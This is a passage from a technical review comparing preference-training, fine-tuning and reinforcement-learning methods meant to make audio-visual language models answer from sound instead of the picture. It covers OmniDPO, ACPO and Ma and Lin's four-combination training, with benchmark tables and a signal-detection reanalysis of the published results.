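| THUD recipe (May 2026) | The right verdict on whether the sound is on time | The verdict that would suit the other version of the clip |

The first method comes from *OmniDPO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which built 9,141 training pairs from 1,076 videos. In some pairs, the preferred answer came from a vision-language model given the video and another model's written description of the sound, and the rejected answer came from the same vision-language model without the description. The remaining pairs keep the preferred answer fixed and train the model to find it less likely when random noise obscures the picture or the sound.

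The sound and picture don't contradict each other in any of these pairs. If a clip shows a dog barking and noise is added to its audio, the picture still points to the right answer. *Don't Let the Video Speak* raises this objection and replaces the noise with swapped soundtracks, in a method called audio-contrastive preference optimisation (ACPO).

ACPO starts from 5,000 captioned clips, and GPT-5 splits each caption into what a person could see and what a person could hear. In the siren scene, one kind of pair would ask the model to describe what it hears, with "a siren wails" as the preferred answer and "a woman walks a dog past a blue car" as the rejected one. The other kind keeps the caption constant and changes the soundtrack. If the original clip had a barking dog and its caption mentioned the bark, the model should find that caption less likely once a siren has replaced the bark:

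$$\log p_\theta(y_A \mid v_A, a_A) > \log p_\theta(y_A \mid v_A, a_B).$$

Here $v_A$, $a_A$ and $y_A$ are the clip's picture, sound and caption, and $a_B$ is the substitute sound. Only the second kind of pair directly penalises the most common error, an invented bark, because the rejected answer in the first kind describes sights. OmniDPO's pairs make up 40% of ACPO's training batches, so ACPO's results reflect both methods.

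The ablations support the idea that conflict between sound and picture matters. When the model was trained on only the first kind of pair, its accuracy on AVHBench's sound questions was lowest if the clips kept their original soundtracks. When it was trained on only the second kind, it lost accuracy on questions about the picture, which *Don't Let the Video Speak* interprets as overcorrection towards the sound.

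### Training on timing

Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni, which had labelled 98% of shifted clips as synchronised. They first used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on edited accident clips, then DPO on 10,000 pairs, some about timing and some about ordinary video. The timing pairs use each clip twice, intact and shifted, and the preferred answer for one version is the rejected answer for the other. A model that labels every clip as out of sync therefore gets half of the timing pairs wrong.

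The table gives accuracy in per cent. The middle column is a version that used supervised fine-tuning alone on the same mixture of data.

| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning only | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| THUD synchronisation | 34.3 | 76.1 | 83.1 |
| VGGSoundSync (outside test) | 36.8 | 46.7 | 56.4 |
| Video-MME (general video) | 69.2 | 43.8 | 70.1 |
| LVBench (long video) | 49.1 | 40.8 | 52.1 |
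| WorldSense (sound and picture) | 50.3 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Daily-Omni (sound and picture) | 68.2 | 66.9 | 67.9 |

The first row is a very large gain, and it can't come from a new habit of answering "out of sync". The score averages intact, late and early clips, so even a model that got every late and early clip right would need at least

$$3 \times 83.1 - 200 = 49.3\%$$

of the intact ones to reach 83.1%. The trained model also did worse on small offsets than on large ones, as Gemini had. But the THUD test uses the same kind of accident clip as the training data. The outside test is the better guide to what the model can do with other footage, and there the gain was about 20 points instead of 49.

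It's less clear which part of the training produced the improvement. Supervised fine-tuning on the first set of synchronisation examples had already raised the THUD score to 73.9%, so DPO added about nine points to a gain of nearly 40. Another DPO mixture, which replaced the intact-and-shifted pairs with answers that had altered events or times, scored 83.0% on THUD and 56.6% on VGGSoundSync. With 142 clips in three versions each, the sampling error is nearly two points, so the two DPO mixtures are tied.

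Wen and colleagues argue that DPO protects general ability, since fine-tuning alone on the mixture lowered the Video-MME score by 25 points. But DPO began from a different fine-tuned checkpoint, for which they report no general scores, so it may have restored lost ability or started from a model that never lost it.

Wen and colleagues found that training on timing alone brought only marginal gains on muted and swapped clips. The model had apparently learned to compare the times of events, not a general habit of checking the sound before describing it. After a small amount of supervised training on both of these edits, it beat the original model by an average of 28 points over the three edits. If its synchronisation score stayed at 83.1%, the gains on muting and swapping must have averaged about 18 points. Wen and colleagues credit the 28 points to the 10,000-pair recipe in their abstract,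 but they describe this extra training in their experiments. They report that the trained model also raised few false alarms on intact clips, particularly for swaps, though they show this in a chart and give no rates in the text. They say they haven't yet done a complete training study for muting and swapping.

### Better discrimination or a different threshold

OmniDPO and ACPO both report higher accuracy on AVHBench's sound questions. A model that says "yes" too often can gain accuracy just by saying it less, so we need a measure that separates the ability to tell present sounds from absent ones from the threshold for saying "yes". Signal detection theory supplies one,

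$$d' = z(r) - z(f),$$

where $r$ and $f$ are, as before, the "yes" shares for present and absent sounds, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If a model only changes its threshold, $r$ and $f$ move together and $d'$ stays put. This assumes that the model's evidence is about equally spread for present and absent sounds. The table derives $f$ and $d'$ from the published scores, and also $r$ for the last two rows.

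| Model and training | "Yes" to present sounds (%) | "Yes" to absent sounds (%) | Accuracy (%) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, OmniDPO | 98.8 → 94.9 | 63.6 → 39.9 | 67.6 → 77.5 | 1.9 → 1.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6, OmniDPO | 78.6 → 80.7 | 33.0 → 27.3 | 72.8 → 76.7 | 1.2 → 1.5 |
| VideoLLaMA2, ACPO | 88.5 → 82.8 | 40.5 → 23.0 | 74.0 → 79.9 | 1.4 → 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, ACPO | 99 → 98 | 65 → 60 | 66.7 → 69.3 | 1.9 → 1.9 |
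| Video-SALMONN 2, ACPO | 43 → 79 | 17 → 41 | 63.2 → 68.8 | 0.8 → 1.0 |

OmniDPO's largest gain on sound, nearly ten points for Qwen2.5-Omni, seems to come from a higher threshold for saying that a sound is present. The model confirmed far fewer absent sounds, which is useful, but it was no better at telling present sounds from absent ones. On questions about the picture, the same training raised the model's $d'$ from 1.4 to 2.1. MiniCPM-o and VideoLLaMA2 did improve modestly on sound.

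The scores in the last row imply that Video-SALMONN 2 confirmed about 41% of absent sounds after training, up from 17%. *Don't Let the Video Speak* presents the result as a reduction in audio hallucination because accuracy and F1 both rose. But the model had been missing most of the sounds that were there, and training made it more likely to say "yes" whether or not a sound was present.

ACPO's results on free descriptions are harder to explain by a threshold. After ACPO training, the overlap (CIDEr) between VideoLLaMA2's descriptions of the sound in 400 swapped clips and the reference descriptions rose from 13.1 to 30.6. Training the same model on OmniDPO's pairs gave 18.9. ACPO also raised the overlap on the original clips, from 27.9 to 43.6, and descriptions of the picture changed little. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the references, and people checked a tenth of them.

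The training slightly lowered accuracy on CMM's items with misleading sound, from 85.0% to 83.5%. *Don't Let the Video Speak* suggests that a model that ignores sound can't be misled by it, so any method that gets the model to use sound will expose it to this error. That seems right, and is a reason to test models on both misleading sound and misleading video after training.

### Supervised training on both questions

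Chen and colleagues, who created MMA-Bench, used supervised fine-tuning without preference pairs. They took 1,207 clips from AudioSet's training set, each with one clear, visible sound source, and made ten more versions of each with swapped soundtracks, for a total of 13,277 clips.

This training raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on sound with the wrong picture from 25.2% to 79.8%. The training and test clips came from the same collection and passed through the same automatic filter, so AVHBench is the fairer test. In Ma and Lin's comparison of published results, the tuning raised accuracy on AVHBench's sound questions by 8.2 points, from 71.7%, but did not improve matching. MoD-DPO++, a preference-training method in the same comparison, improved matching by 15.0 points.

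*Don't Let the Video Speak* reports that supervised training on swapped clips did not improve VideoLLaMA2's accuracy on AVHBench. Accuracy stayed at 74.0% on questions about sound and fell from 77.2% to 64.3% on questions about what is visible. That training used captions as targets, whereas Chen and colleagues trained their model to choose a class for the stream named in the question. This may partly explain why the results differed, but the models were also different. Together, the two results suggest that exposure to swapped soundtracks is not enough on its own.

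### Training on all four combinations

Ma and Lin's September 2026 study is the most careful test of what the training data must contain. They fixed their hypotheses and pass criteria in advance and kept a test set sealed until they had frozen every model. They also tested directly whether a model had merely learned to say "mismatch".

They first measure how much each stream affects an answer. For each of the four combinations of image and sound described earlier, the margin is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Here is an invented example for a question about whether a cello is audible.

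| | Sound with a cello | Sound without a cello |
|---|---|---|
| Image with a cello | +3 | +1 |
| Image without a cello | +1 | −1 |

Changing the sound moves the margin by 2 whichever image is present, so the sound's effect is $E_A = 2$. Changing the image also moves it by 2, so $E_V = 2$. The Shortcut Index is the image's share,

$$\text{SI} = \frac{|E_V|}{|E_A| + |E_V|},$$

which is 0.5 here and should be 0 for a question about sound. This model says "yes" if there is a cello in either stream. On the development set, the unmodified Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.48 and MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored 0.55, so the image counted for about as much as the sound.

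The repair trains the model on the same four combinations, each labelled by the stream the question names. Each answer appears once with an intact pair and once with a mismatched one, so neither the irrelevant stream nor the mismatch gives any clue to the label. The model learns only to score the right answer above the wrong one by a set margin. Ma and Lin built 6,176 such examples from MUSIC-AVQA, a set of questions about musical performances, and removed every question and recording that appears in their tests.

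They trained a version of Qwen2.5-Omni that they had already fine-tuned for written reasoning. On the sealed test, full fine-tuning cut the Shortcut Index on sound questions from 0.559 to 0.224. The share of conflicts in which the written answer followed the sound rose by 13.7 percentage points (95% interval 7.4 to 19.7). The results met all seven criteria set in advance.

A lighter version of the training, which adjusts a small set of added weights, served as the reference for three controls. Each control removed one element of the design:

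- **One direction only.** Each pair keeps its two intact combinations and just one of the two mismatched ones. One of the two answers then appears only with intact pairs.
- **Mismatch labels.** The model trains on the conflicts but learns to report a mismatch.
- **Modality dropout.** The labels stay, but one stream goes missing and never contradicts the other.

The figures are percentages of the answers to 510 conflicts. The last column leaves out the answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

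| Training data | Followed the sound | Followed the image | Unreadable | Followed the sound, readable answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.8 | 56.6 | 0.6 | 43.0 |
| All four combinations | 61.3 | 30.5 | 8.2 | 67.0 |
| One direction only | 45.1 | 36.9 | 18.0 | 55.1 |
| Mismatch labels | 33.6 | 29.9 | 36.5 | 52.8 |
| Modality dropout | 43.8 | 41.6 | 14.6 | 51.1 |

### What the unreadable answers change

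The first column follows the rule that Ma and Lin had registered, which counts an unreadable answer as a failure to follow the sound. By that rule, the control trained on one direction of conflict scored only 45.1%, against 42.8% with no training. Among readable answers, the gain was 12 points. Most of the control's unreadable answers had a broken answer tag but an otherwise clear "yes" or "no", so the first column misses much of what the model learned.

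Ma and Lin also scored the answers a third way, accepting a badly formatted reply if its text contained only "yes" or only "no". Under all three scoring rules, the complete set of combinations beat every control by 12 to 31 points. Its lead over one-direction training was about 16 points under the registered rule and 12 under the other two. The smaller figure is a better measure of the training data's effect, since a broken tag has no bearing on which stream the model used.

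The baseline for the readable column is 50%. The questions are yes-or-no and the sound and image support opposite answers, so a model that guesses will follow the sound half the time. The starting model did worse than that because the image biased its answers. Dropout and mismatch labels brought it to about 50%, which removes the bias but doesn't show much use of the sound. Only the complete set moved it well past 50%, and it still gave the wrong answer in a third of the conflicts.

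The mismatch control learned to report conflicts between sound and image instead of resolving them. In about a third of its replies to conflicts, it said explicitly that the two didn't match, and these replies account for nearly all of its unreadable answers. Saying so is correct, but it doesn't answer the question about the cello. A high score on a test like THUD's Swap, which rewards a model for noticing a mismatch, is therefore weak evidence that the model can identify the sound.

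### Intact clips

A model that has learned to rely less on the image could do worse on ordinary recordings, where the image matches the sound. Ma and Lin checked this in two ways on their development set. Measured by comparing the model's scores for the two possible answers, accuracy on sound questions about intact clips rose from 64.2% to 72.3%. When the model wrote out its answer, accuracy was 61.5% before the lighter training and 60.0% after.

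The second result is a better guide to how the model behaves in use. Before training, its written answers were right on 61.5% of intact pairs and followed the sound on 43.1% of conflicts. After training, the figures were 60.0% and 60.8%. A model that ignored the image would score the same on both, so the training seems to have removed most of the image's influence. It didn't make the model better at identifying instruments by sound. Four in ten of its yes-or-no answers about intact pairs were still wrong, though some of these were unreadable.

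Accuracy on picture questions fell by 2.8 points and accuracy on questions that need both streams rose by 3.3, but both changes are within the margin of error.

### Unfamiliar data

Ma and Lin then tested the fully fine-tuned model on AVQA, whose questions concern everyday sounds such as barking. The model met all three criteria, which they had again set in advance. The image's effect on answers to sound questions fell by 62%, and accuracy on intact pairs rose from 68.3% to 82.2%. In a smaller check on 160 conflicts, the share of written answers that followed the sound rose from 44.4% to 62.5%, much as it had for music.

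On AVHBench, accuracy on sound questions rose from 61.9% to 67.7%. The model changed in the opposite direction from OmniDPO's model. It said "yes" to 61.7% of the audible objects, up from 49.1%, and to about 26% of the silent ones, up from about 25%. Every object in these questions is visible, so a model that had started answering from the picture would have said "yes" more often to both kinds. The increase was almost entirely on the audible objects, and $d'$ rose from 0.6 to 0.9. Matching improved by 7.2 points.

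However, these gains look larger because of the starting point. The earlier fine-tuning for written reasoning seems to have damaged the model's use of sound. On AVQA, the sound's effect on the answer was 2.91 for the unmodified Qwen2.5-Omni, 1.56 for the starting model and 1.52 after the repair. The Shortcut Index went from 0.29 to 0.39 and then to 0.22, so about half of the repair's improvement on this measure undid the earlier damage. On AVHBench, other teams measured between 66.7% and 77.4% for the unmodified Qwen2.5-Omni, so the repaired model's 67.7% is no better. Prompts and scoring differ between those tests, but there is not yet evidence that the repaired model beats the unmodified one, which most people would start from.

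The method also worked on MiniCPM-o 2.6, where it halved the Shortcut Index and raised AVHBench accuracy by 1.4 points. The model also answered "yes" to sound questions less often.

### Rewards instead of labels

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers, didn't achieve the same result. Ma and Lin tried six versions on Qwen2.5-Omni. Rewarding correct answers on ordinary clips can't teach a model to separate the streams, because an answer taken from the image earns the same reward as one taken from the sound. In four versions, a judge model also scored the response's description of the input. The image's effect grew in all three of these that were fully evaluated. One judge gave credit for visual descriptions about three times as often as for descriptions of sound, so a reward meant to encourage use of both streams favoured the picture.

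The improvement lasted when the same kind of reinforcement learning followed the repair. The Shortcut Index on the sealed test didn't change over 8,274 training steps, and the share of conflicts in which the answer followed the sound rose by another nine percentage points. Accuracy on AVHBench's sound questions reached 73.2%.

The model's descriptions of the sound have changed much less than its answers. Its response format has a field for describing the audio, which the starting model left empty in nearly every AVHBench response. The field was still empty in more than four out of five responses after the repair, and again after reinforcement learning. Ma and Lin point out that their training includes no target for this description. A model trained this way may correctly answer "no" when asked whether the dog is barking, yet fail to describe the siren.
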